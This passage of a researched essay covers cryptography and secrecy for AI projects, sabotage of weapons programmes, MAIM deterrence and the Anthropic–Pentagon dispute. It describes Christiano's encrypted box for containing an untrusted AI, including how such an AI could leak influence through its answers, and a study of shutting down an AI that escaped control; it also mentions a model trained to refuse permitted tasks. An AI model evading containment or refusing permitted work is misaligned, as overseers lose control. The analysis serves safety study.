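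Anyone could break such a small example by trying every number, and the method can multiply but not add. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first scheme that can do both any number of times, which is enough for any calculation. Each step adds random noise to the encrypted numbers, so the server must periodically run a slow procedure, called bootstrapping, to stop the noise from corrupting the answer. Schneier warned people at the time to separate the theoretical result from practical uses.

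The method has become much faster since then but is still very slow. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model with eight billion weights, on a single A100 chip with the user's input encrypted. They estimated the speed by timing the parts of one of the model's 32 layers. Each layer took 3.02 seconds, so generating one token (a word or part of a word) would take about 97 seconds. Bootstrapping accounted for more than half of that time.

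Without encryption, the same chip has to read about 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes roughly a hundredth of a second. Encryption therefore makes the model about 10,000 times slower, so a 300-word answer would take around eleven hours.

More chips help somewhat. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the same model takes to read an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. One H100 took 94.5 seconds and eight took 25.3, so eight chips were less than four times as fast as one. Without encryption, one H100 would need less than a hundredth of a second, so the slowdown on one chip is again a factor of about 10,000 or more.

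Yu and colleagues' system hides the customer's question from the company running the model, but the company still holds the weights in readable form. That would suit a hospital that doesn't want to show patients' records to an AI company, but not a developer who wants to hide a model from the owner of a rented computer. Encrypting the weights as well would make the system slower, because multiplying two encrypted numbers takes longer than multiplying an encrypted number by an ordinary one.

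Training is harder still, because the weights change at every step and depend on the encrypted data. Researchers have trained simple statistical models on encrypted data, and in 2024 Rho and colleagues adapted a small language model by training a few added weights. If training from scratch slowed down by a factor of 10,000, a run that normally takes 40 days would take about 1,100 years. Nobody has measured the slowdown for a large model, and it could well be greater.

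### Splitting a secret among machines

Secure multi-party computation divides each secret number among several machines. Suppose the secret is 25, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum. Three machines receive the numbers 7, 90 and 28, which add up to 125, whose last two digits are 25. A second secret, 30, is split into 61, 14 and 55.

To add the secrets, each machine adds its own two pieces. The results are 68, 4 and 83, which add up to 155. Keeping only the last two digits gives 55, the correct answer. Even two machines working together could not find either secret, but the three owners can recover both if they pool their pieces.

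Machines can add without communicating, but they must exchange messages to multiply, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for each token. Yu and colleagues note that these methods either send a lot of data or need an extra party that does not collude with the others. PUMA, a system described in 2023, took about five minutes to generate one token with a seven-billion-weight model on three servers. SIGMA, published the next year, ran a 13-billion-weight model in about 40 seconds using graphics chips. It was faster partly because a trusted party had prepared random numbers in advance.

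Training experiments have mostly used much smaller models. In 2022 the Piranha project at Berkeley took a little over a day to train an image-recognition network that an ordinary graphics chip can train in minutes.

The method works best when the owners of the machines have little reason to cooperate. A single court order could cover three data centres in the same country. Putting them in three rival countries would make collusion less likely, but every message between them would have to travel further.

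### Protected processors

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while the chip computes on unencrypted numbers. Suppose a company wants to run its model on a rented server. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer installed. The company checks the signature and sends the key that decrypts the model weights only if the fingerprint matches its own program. The server's owner can switch the machine off but sees only encrypted data in its memory.

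This slows computation far less than the purely mathematical methods do. Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 lost only 4 to 8% of its speed when running language models in protected mode.

Training can slow down much more, because the chips have to encrypt and check everything they exchange. In another study that year, Lee and colleagues found that training steps on four protected chips took eight times as long on average, and over 40 times as long in the worst case. Nvidia says that its newer Blackwell chips encrypt these links in hardware and run at nearly full speed.

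A processor's built-in protections are vulnerable when somebody else has the hardware. In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, which used inexpensive equipment attached to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Between them, the attacks defeated protections on Intel and AMD processors.

In two of the attacks, the researchers recovered the secret keys that processors use to prove they are genuine. With such a key, a dishonest owner could convince a customer that an unprotected server was protected. The TEE.fail team showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's protected chips, which rely on the processor beside them. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and program checks also rely on the main processor's protected mode.

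Intel and AMD answered that physical attacks are outside these products' threat models, the sets of attacks they are designed to resist. The manufacturers had not promised protection against physical attacks, though some customers may have expected it. Confidential computing defends well against a remote hacker or a curious administrator, but much less well against a government that has seized the data centre or a volunteer who has the computer at home.

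### Training on other people's computers

Several groups have now tried something like Yudkowsky's network of home computers by training language models over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from those of large companies that train one model across several of their own data centres. The companies can afford fast private links, but volunteers have to use ordinary connections.

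Connection speed was the main obstacle. Computers that train a model together normally have to compare results after every step, which means sending about as much data as the model itself contains. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits a second. At that speed, each update to a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about eight days, and the complete training run would take 5,000 years.

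Engineers have got around this by making computers communicate less often and send less data each time. The table shows three of the results. Its last column uses the usual estimate of six calculations per weight for each token of training text.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | What each participant held | Training calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s at about 14 sites | The whole model | 6 × 10²² |
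| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 17 participants at a time, with at least eight B200s each | The whole model | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over the run, mostly with consumer graphics cards | One of seven parts | 3 × 10²² |

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest of these runs. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps and then worked out how much each weight had changed. From every block of 4,096 changes, they sent only the 64 largest. Each took up 14 bits, 12 of them to record its position. Compared with sending every change at 32 bits, this reduced the data by a factor of:

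(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Each participant's computer saved the changes it had not sent and added them to the next round, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. The participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, which kept their chips busy almost 95% of the time.

Yudkowsky wanted a design that would keep working even if some participants were saboteurs, and the Covenant-72B run had a version of this. A program tested whether contributions improved the model on small samples of text, and rejected suspicious contributions. The run also limited the size of each contribution so no single participant could dominate the result.

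But the participants used servers with eight B200 GPUs, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, rather than home computers. The group also stored its updates with Cloudflare, an American company that a government could have pressured. A public blockchain recorded at least 70 participants, so any outsider could tell roughly how many people were involved.

Covenant-72B may not have been the largest such run. In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-weight model with China Mobile in July 2025 over links of one gigabit a second. The company promised to publish the weights and test results only after retraining the model in public.

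Pluralis-8B came closer to the home-computer idea. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split the model into seven consecutive parts because a consumer graphics card cannot train all of it. Each machine did the calculations for its own part and passed on the compressed results. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, and the software sent work around any that had disappeared. The network got 63% as much training from each unit of computing power as a central cluster of H100s would have.

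The total was still small. At the speed assumed earlier, about 20 H100s could have finished the run in the same 40 days, so hundreds of contributors' machines had matched roughly three ordinary data-centre servers. The run also depended more on a central operator than Yudkowsky's plan would. A single program operated by Pluralis, the company behind the project, controlled which machines could join, and other company services saved the model as it trained.

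### How far behind, and who gets a copy?

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 65.6%. Meta released Llama-2-70B in 2023, so the internet project was almost three years behind an open model that was not the best of its time.

Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computation than leading models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B, finished a few months later, did not close this gap. The computation used by internet projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. If both rates continued, the internet projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

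Epoch AI doubts that they will do so this decade, because they would have to gather an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak. A network of that size running for 100 days could do about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, similar to the number used to train GPT-4. Folding@home's volunteers were helping medical research, and it is unclear whether as many would help a secretive AI project.

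Even so, these projects matter for anyone trying to restrict AI. Covenant-72B used about half the computation allowed by the strictest treaty proposal discussed earlier, with no large data centre for satellites to find.

Keeping the model itself secret is harder. Anyone with the required hardware could join the Covenant-72B training run and receive the complete model, which the group published anyway. Splitting the model, as Pluralis did, is safer because no participant needs all of it. But a thief might collect all seven parts by repeatedly leaving and rejoining.

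*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes defending a model by repeatedly changing its parts, so that parts stolen at different times do not work together. Suppose that on Monday the first part of a model multiplies its results by 2 before passing them on, and the second part divides them by 2. The model works as before. If both parts switch to 5 on Tuesday, a thief who combines Monday's first part with Tuesday's second part gets results that are 2/5 of what they should be. The real method uses more complicated transformations and applies them often.

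This should stop someone who collects one part at a time, but not someone who controls a machine at every stage at once. A state could arrange that by signing up seven or more machines under different names. Homomorphic encryption would close this gap in principle, but at a 10,000-fold slowdown, all the Pluralis machines together would have done about as much work as one five-hundredth of an H100. Confidential computing wouldn't help much either, because consumer graphics cards generally lack it and their owners can open the case.

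### Locking an AI in

Encryption can also protect everyone else from a dangerous program. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagined researchers who had designed an extremely intelligent AI that they could not trust. They wanted it to design a safe AI, but were afraid of letting it affect the world in any other way. Even heat or radio signals from its computer might give it some influence.

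Christiano proposed running the AI under homomorphic encryption and keeping the private key elsewhere. The operators encrypt the AI's program and all the data they give it. They destroy the AI when it finishes. A second encrypted program checks whether the output meets a standard they set in advance, and they decrypt only the yes-or-no answer. If it is yes, they run the new, safe AI under encryption too and decrypt only its message.

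The security argument works by contradiction. If the encrypted AI could affect the outside world in a way that a computer could detect, someone could tell its encrypted program from an encrypted harmless one by watching for the effect. That would break the encryption, so if the encryption is secure, the AI can have no such effect.

In a simpler use, the choice of task limits how much the AI can communicate. If the operators ask for the two prime factors of 8,051, smaller one first, the only correct answer is 83 and 97, which anyone can check by multiplying. The AI can choose whether to answer, but has no other way to send a message. If a task has 1,024 acceptable answers, the AI can pass on ten bits of information by choosing among them, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An essay would give it far more room to influence its readers.

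Christiano admitted that homomorphic encryption was very inefficient and that equipment using the private key might leak it. The AI in his story needed a couple of hours to do its work. If encryption made it 10,000 times slower, the same work would take more than two years. A superintelligent AI would also probably be much larger than the models in today's experiments.

Much of the online discussion was about how to test whether an AI is safe. One commenter argued that proofs designed to keep a trusted team's AI safe as it developed would not be strong enough to check an AI supplied by a hostile superintelligence. Another reply pointed out that the AI could supply the proof itself, since checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But the researchers would still need to define "safe" precisely, and Christiano conceded that certifying safety would probably be incredibly difficult.

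The box also doesn't suit much of what companies now want from AI. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Inside Christiano's box they could not have attacked anyone, but they also couldn't have used the internet or other programs, except for copies encrypted along with them. His idea makes more sense for a few mathematical questions whose answers people can check and for which a long wait might be acceptable.

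### Proving that the AI exists

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considered a problem closer to the Extropians' worries. Someone who invented a superintelligent AI might want recognition or investment, but an announcement would attract thieves, companies and governments. In 2012 he suggested that the inventor use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces another person that a claim is true without revealing why it is true.

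A common example involves a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend holds the balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, and shows them again. Someone who sees colour can always tell whether he swapped them, while a bluffer would be right half the time. A bluffer has about a one in a million chance (0.5²⁰) of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend knows that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

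Yampolskiy's version uses puzzles that he argued only a genuinely intelligent machine can solve, similar to the CAPTCHA tests that websites use to block automated visitors. The inventor shows the program's answers but keeps the program secret. Demonstrating superintelligence would require puzzles too hard or too numerous for a hidden team of people to solve.

The argument is less certain than it is with the balls, because a doubter cannot calculate the odds that someone has found an unintelligent shortcut for a kind of puzzle, as they can for guessing a colour correctly 20 times. Computers now solve many CAPTCHAs that their designers once thought required human intelligence. The answers also reveal more than a true zero-knowledge proof would, since a rival who collected enough of them could train an imitation.

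Even a perfect proof would protect only the contents of the invention. Once the inventor convinced a government that the machine existed, officials would have good reason to look for it.

### Which goals does encryption serve?

Encryption mainly keeps information confidential. Encrypting stored files and messages adds very little overhead, and every project should do it. Confidential computing also protects data during use, usually with a small loss of speed, but the project must trust the chip makers and anyone who can reach the machines. Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation require less of that trust, but they are far too slow for training a leading model and practical only for small or very valuable calculations.

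Cryptography helps much less with concealment, and the strongest methods can make a project harder to hide. If homomorphic encryption made a 100-chip project 10,000 times slower, the project would need about a million chips to finish in the same time, more than any known site has today. An upload that could run on 1,000 chips would need ten million. Encryption also would not hide the microscopes and tissue samples needed to make the upload, so Yudkowsky was right that PGP would be little help to an uploading laboratory.

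Protection against interference depends mostly on who has the keys and copies. Digital signatures let members check that nobody has altered their code. A government that seizes encrypted disks may not be able to use the model, but it has still taken the machines and stopped the work.

Splitting the key is a compromise between relying on one keyholder and giving every member a full copy. With a method Adi Shamir published in 1979, five people can each hold a piece of a key, and any three pieces can rebuild it. If the group also keeps encrypted backups in several places, its work can survive the arrest of two members. But a government that arrests three and persuades them to cooperate can decrypt everything.

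## Can outsiders or a government stop or seize a project they have found?

Split keys and backups may save a project's files from a raid, but the project still needs people, machines and buildings. Governments have attacked all three in other countries' weapons programmes, usually causing shorter delays than they hoped. A government can use the law instead if the project is in its own country.

| Target | Damage | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
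|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant, Norway, 1943 to 1944 | Equipment and most of Germany's supply | Months for the first raid, disputed overall | Repaired the plant, then abandoned it |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Reactor destroyed | Disputed, from none to several years | Began a larger secret programme |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Reactor destroyed | No known second attempt | Cleared the site and denied everything |
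| Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet), about 2009 to 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Replaced the machines and added more |
| Iranian scientists, 2010 to 2020 | Five killed | Unknown | Appointed successors, enriched further |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Three main sites badly damaged, at least 14 scientists killed | From a few months to two years | Suspended cooperation with inspectors |

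### Attacks on weapons programmes

During the Second World War, German physicists needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, for an experimental reactor. Misleading measurements had led them to reject graphite, the main alternative, so they depended on a single plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, destroying about 500 kilograms of it. German engineers had the plant running again within months. American bombers attacked that November, and the Germans decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

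Kurt Diebner, one of the German physicists, later blamed their failure to get a reactor working on the loss of Norwegian heavy water. The sabotage may not have prevented a bomb, because German officials had already decided in 1942 against building the industry a bomb would require.

Historians argue most about Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israeli aircraft destroyed in June 1981, before it had started running. The political science blog Duck of Minerva quotes a popular account in which the bombing ended Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions for good. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the bombing substantially delayed Iraq's nuclear program, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons and French technicians or international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. He also thinks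 the attack may have made Saddam more determined.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraqi scientists onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later they were close to being able to build a bomb. Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who defected, said the programme had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed much of his story, though inspectors found a very large programme in 1991.

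The value of the Osirak raid therefore depends on what Saddam would have done without it. If he would have sought a bomb anyway, the raid closed off one route to it and gained Israel some time. If he had not yet decided, the raid may have helped cause the weapons programme that Israel feared.

Syria reacted differently when Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007. President Bashar al-Assad did not retaliate, and Israel did not officially admit the raid until 2018, which made it easier for him to say that nothing important had happened. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel’s preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, says the strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. But nobody has shown that Syria began another reactor. It had relied on North Korean help, and civil war broke out in 2011.

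Stuxnet, a computer worm, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. American officials told the New York Times that it had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising.

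Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012. Another, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb and was running the country's atomic energy organisation within months. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western agencies regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons research. Iran's parliament responded with a law requiring enrichment to 20%, far above the level ordinary power stations use. Killing experienced people removes tacit knowledge, but Iran had been training nuclear engineers for decades, and no public evidence shows how much the killings delayed its nuclear programme.

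In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States then dropped 14 of its largest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by only a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since rebuilding Fordow would take much longer than setting up a few centrifuges elsewhere. Iran also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further, and inspectors could no longer verify where it was.

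In *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme*, Messmer (2024) cited Osirak as a warning about miscalculation. The 2025 strikes did not settle the conflict, and by March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes attacks on nuclear facilities as relatively rare, so any general rule about them rests on few cases. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that precise strikes may halt a programme temporarily but can drive it underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security. The risk is greater when the target already has advanced nuclear skills. Iran and Syria fit this pattern, since Iran could make its own centrifuges, while Syria had bought a reactor it would have struggled to replace.

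### Threatening to sabotage AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening such attacks. A state that got there first might be able to overpower everyone else, even countries with nuclear weapons, so its rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it finished. If every state expected this, none would gain much by racing. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

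Under MAIM, states would first spy on a rival's project, then try covert sabotage through hackers or insiders. If that failed, they could openly attack the computers or their power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that clear warnings would lead to negotiations long before any state bombed a data centre.

They also want data centres to remain vulnerable. A country that started moving its AI into bunkers would look as if it were preparing to dominate everyone else, and a rival might attack before the bunkers were ready. The SL5 design, which tries to keep out spies and saboteurs, could create this suspicion.

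In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM differs from MAD because states would attack to prevent a project from succeeding, rather than to punish an attack. They compare it to the efforts to stop Iran's nuclear work. The comparison suggests that MAIM would share the weaknesses of those efforts, especially the difficulty of stopping a determined state for more than a year or two.

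### Seeing the danger in time

MAIM works only if states can see a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that developers might hide data centres or spread training across many sites. Even if outsiders can see a project, they may not be able to tell how capable its AI is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, makes poor visibility its main objection and also raises the concern that a sudden advance could catch rivals off guard.

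Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They point out that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and have weak security, so spies can learn a lot. They also expect states to agree on inspections eventually. The first reply is only partly convincing. Any race is dangerous when rivals don't know what the others are doing, but a policy of pre-emptive attack gives officials more reason to act on a bad guess.

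Agreeing on inspections could take years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its comparison of AI and arms control with a dispute in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered at most three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest for outsiders to detect.

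A state that sees a rival's project clearly still has to decide at what point it can no longer tolerate it. Nuclear powers accept that their rivals have missiles, and respond only to a launch. Wildeford and Delaney say AI development has no equally clear point at which to respond. A country could improve its systems in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They also doubt that governments would be confident enough in the theory of superintelligence to attack a rival for training a model, which everyone currently treats as normal.

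Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that this process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to intervene. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if necessary.

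They also argue that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. But everyone would recognise a national blackout as a hostile act, whereas the change from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them could happen gradually inside one company. The building would look the same from outside, and employees might disagree about when the change happened.

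### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would reliably stop a project. Its owners could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere, and would probably have copies of the model. An attack would do the most damage when a developer had few spare chips. For example, if a project lost half its computing power in the middle of a four-month training run, each remaining month of work would take two months.

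Stealing a model may be easier than stopping it. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that theft could serve the same purpose as sabotage by narrowing the gap between rivals. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model. Theft would weaken China's motive to bomb anything, but it would also put a dangerous model in more hands.

Even effective sabotage might not deter a state from trying. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that giving up an AI programme costs a state about as much as losing it to an attack. Suppose success is worth V, the attempt costs c, and q is the chance that a rival will stop it. If the state loses nothing else in an attack, it should keep going whenever:

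(1 − q) × V > c

If success is worth 20 times what the programme costs, a 90% chance of sabotage isn't enough to deter the attempt, because the remaining 10% chance of success is worth twice the cost. To deter it, a rival would need a better than 95% chance of sabotaging the programme, or would have to threaten something beyond the programme itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some state might race anyway. They say sabotage threats would still force it to spend money on protection, which raises c, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, giving others a stronger case for further action. These advantages would slow the race rather than prevent it.

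Further action could also escalate the conflict. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might fear nuclear war more than American dominance, in which case their threat to sabotage American AI would not be credible. The United States could also refuse to accept MAIM, strengthen its data centres and threaten massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear agreements.

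Rehman and colleagues object that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think those words better describe the race for superintelligence, and treat sabotage as self-defence. The saboteur and its target could both believe they were defending themselves, which is one reason the conflict might be hard to contain.

Some American policy analysts now discuss such attacks openly. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* describes a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, on what the US government might do if China were about to develop human-level AI first. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and calls bombing the most dangerous option.

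Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres show that data centres are vulnerable in wartime. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that Iran targeted two in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Iran later threatened a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates but did not strike it. The Wire China's *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived* (2026) reports that defenders in the Gulf were using missiles worth millions of dollars against cheap drones.

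This supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that states can physically damage AI infrastructure. It was not a test of MAIM, however, because Iran was already at war and was not trying to prevent superintelligence. It also provides little evidence about whether a state could do such damage in peacetime without starting a war.

Yudkowsky once wanted to protect an AI project from government raids, but in 2023 he called for an international agreement to limit AI, whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. *Refining MAIM*, published by the institute he founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses this idea alongside the newer MAIM proposal. Both work only if outsiders can detect a particular level of progress and interrupt it before anyone builds AI smarter than people.

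### Secrecy by law

A project's own government can avoid most of these problems because it can send officials with a court order. The United States has several laws it might use, but Congress wrote them for other purposes.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if a defence agency decides that publishing it would harm national security. This applies even if the government paid for none of the work. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it, and breaking it can lead to two years in prison. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s.

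In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. After he and his university protested publicly, officials withdrew the order within months. An AI company can avoid such orders more easily by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

The rules for nuclear weapons are much stricter. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about how to design or make these weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if they don't work for the government. People call this the "born secret" doctrine. The 1946 act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material in the country, which is the nearest American precedent for the confiscation that Yudkowsky predicted.

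The doctrine has had only one important test in court. In March 1979 a judge stopped The Progressive, a magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper printed similar information, so higher courts never decided whether the doctrine violates the constitutional right to free speech. Congress has passed no equivalent law for AI, and such a law would be hard to apply now that so many researchers have published the basic methods.

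### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks.

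Lawfare reports that Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the act would let the government compel the company to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth gave him until Friday 27 February to agree. It is uncertain whether the act goes that far. The government has commonly used it to make companies deliver existing products sooner, but using it to make Anthropic drop its restrictions or retrain its model would be new. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) warned that the Pentagon was risking a massive legal fight.

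Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that officials had also warned that they could declare Anthropic a supply chain risk. When Amodei refused, the Pentagon did so under two laws, instead of taking control of Anthropic's technology. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says officials gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

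Anthropic challenged both decisions in court, and on 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled in its favour on one. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), she wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them. She noted that a proposal to use the Defense Production Act made sense only if Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling it a threat. The department had also kept negotiating with the company after acting against it.

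Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a Washington appeals court voted two to one to uphold the second designation. According to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law was about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They accepted that Anthropic might train its model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted under the contract.

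The ruling applied only to Anthropic's Defense Department work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the company had challenged it by mid-November. In the meantime, the restrictions stayed in force despite Anthropic's victory in California. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government may now be able to use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

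### Has the expected confiscation happened?

As of December 2026, the American government had not publicly confiscated a leading AI company or its models. In 1999, Yudkowsky predicted confiscation most firmly for nanotechnology. That prediction has not had a fair test, because Zyvex never built the machines he thought the government would take.

Jeff Davis came closer when he predicted that the government would recruit people working on AI. Yudkowsky replied that he would "jump at the chance" to help, provided nobody loaded the AI down with controls, which he thought were technically impossible. In 2026 the positions were reversed, with Anthropic insisting on restrictions and the military wanting them removed. The Extropians expected officials to care about AI's military value but overlooked how much the government could get by buying it. As a large customer, the Pentagon could also pressure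 Anthropic without seizing anything.

Seizure would be physically easy, because the largest data centres have known addresses. Running the project afterwards would be harder, because the government would need engineers who understood the system, and many of them could resign. Congress passed the 1946 law after the atomic bomb had proved its power, so we can't infer from the lack of a similar law today what Congress would do if an AI proved equally decisive.

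Officials might not even be able to shut a dangerous system down quickly. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that if an AI escaped its operator's control but was still running on identifiable hardware, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut its power fast enough. If the companies would not act voluntarily, the government would probably have to go to court. Even if officials cut the grid power, backup generators and batteries might keep the computers running, as on-site power did at data centres when the grid connection failed in two recent events.

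A widely copied program is harder still to stop. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. American customs officials investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting encryption without a licence, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then, even convicting him would not have allowed them to recall the program.

The same would be true of a finished AI model that thousands of people had downloaded. An unfinished project is more vulnerable because its members have to keep working on it. In 2022 Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, a program that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. The program kept running without him, but a court later sentenced him to more than five years in prison. Yudkowsky's scattered AI project might have survived a similar arrest, but the remaining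 programmers would have had to decide whether to keep working and risk arrest themselves.

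## Does secrecy make dangerous research safer?

Hiding a project from thieves and foreign governments also hides it from people who might notice that it is about to cause an accident. Physicists argued about this trade-off in 1939, before any government had asked them to keep their research secret.

### Szilard's campaign

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, moved to England in 1933 to escape the Nazis. He was already thinking about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits releases particles that split others. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy on principle and thought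 his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was in the form he then imagined.

In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that chemists in Germany had split uranium. A chain reaction might be possible if each split nucleus released more than one neutron, since neutrons can split other nuclei. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep any such finding secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" As Szilard later told it, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Both Szilard and Fermi thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by preparing for it.

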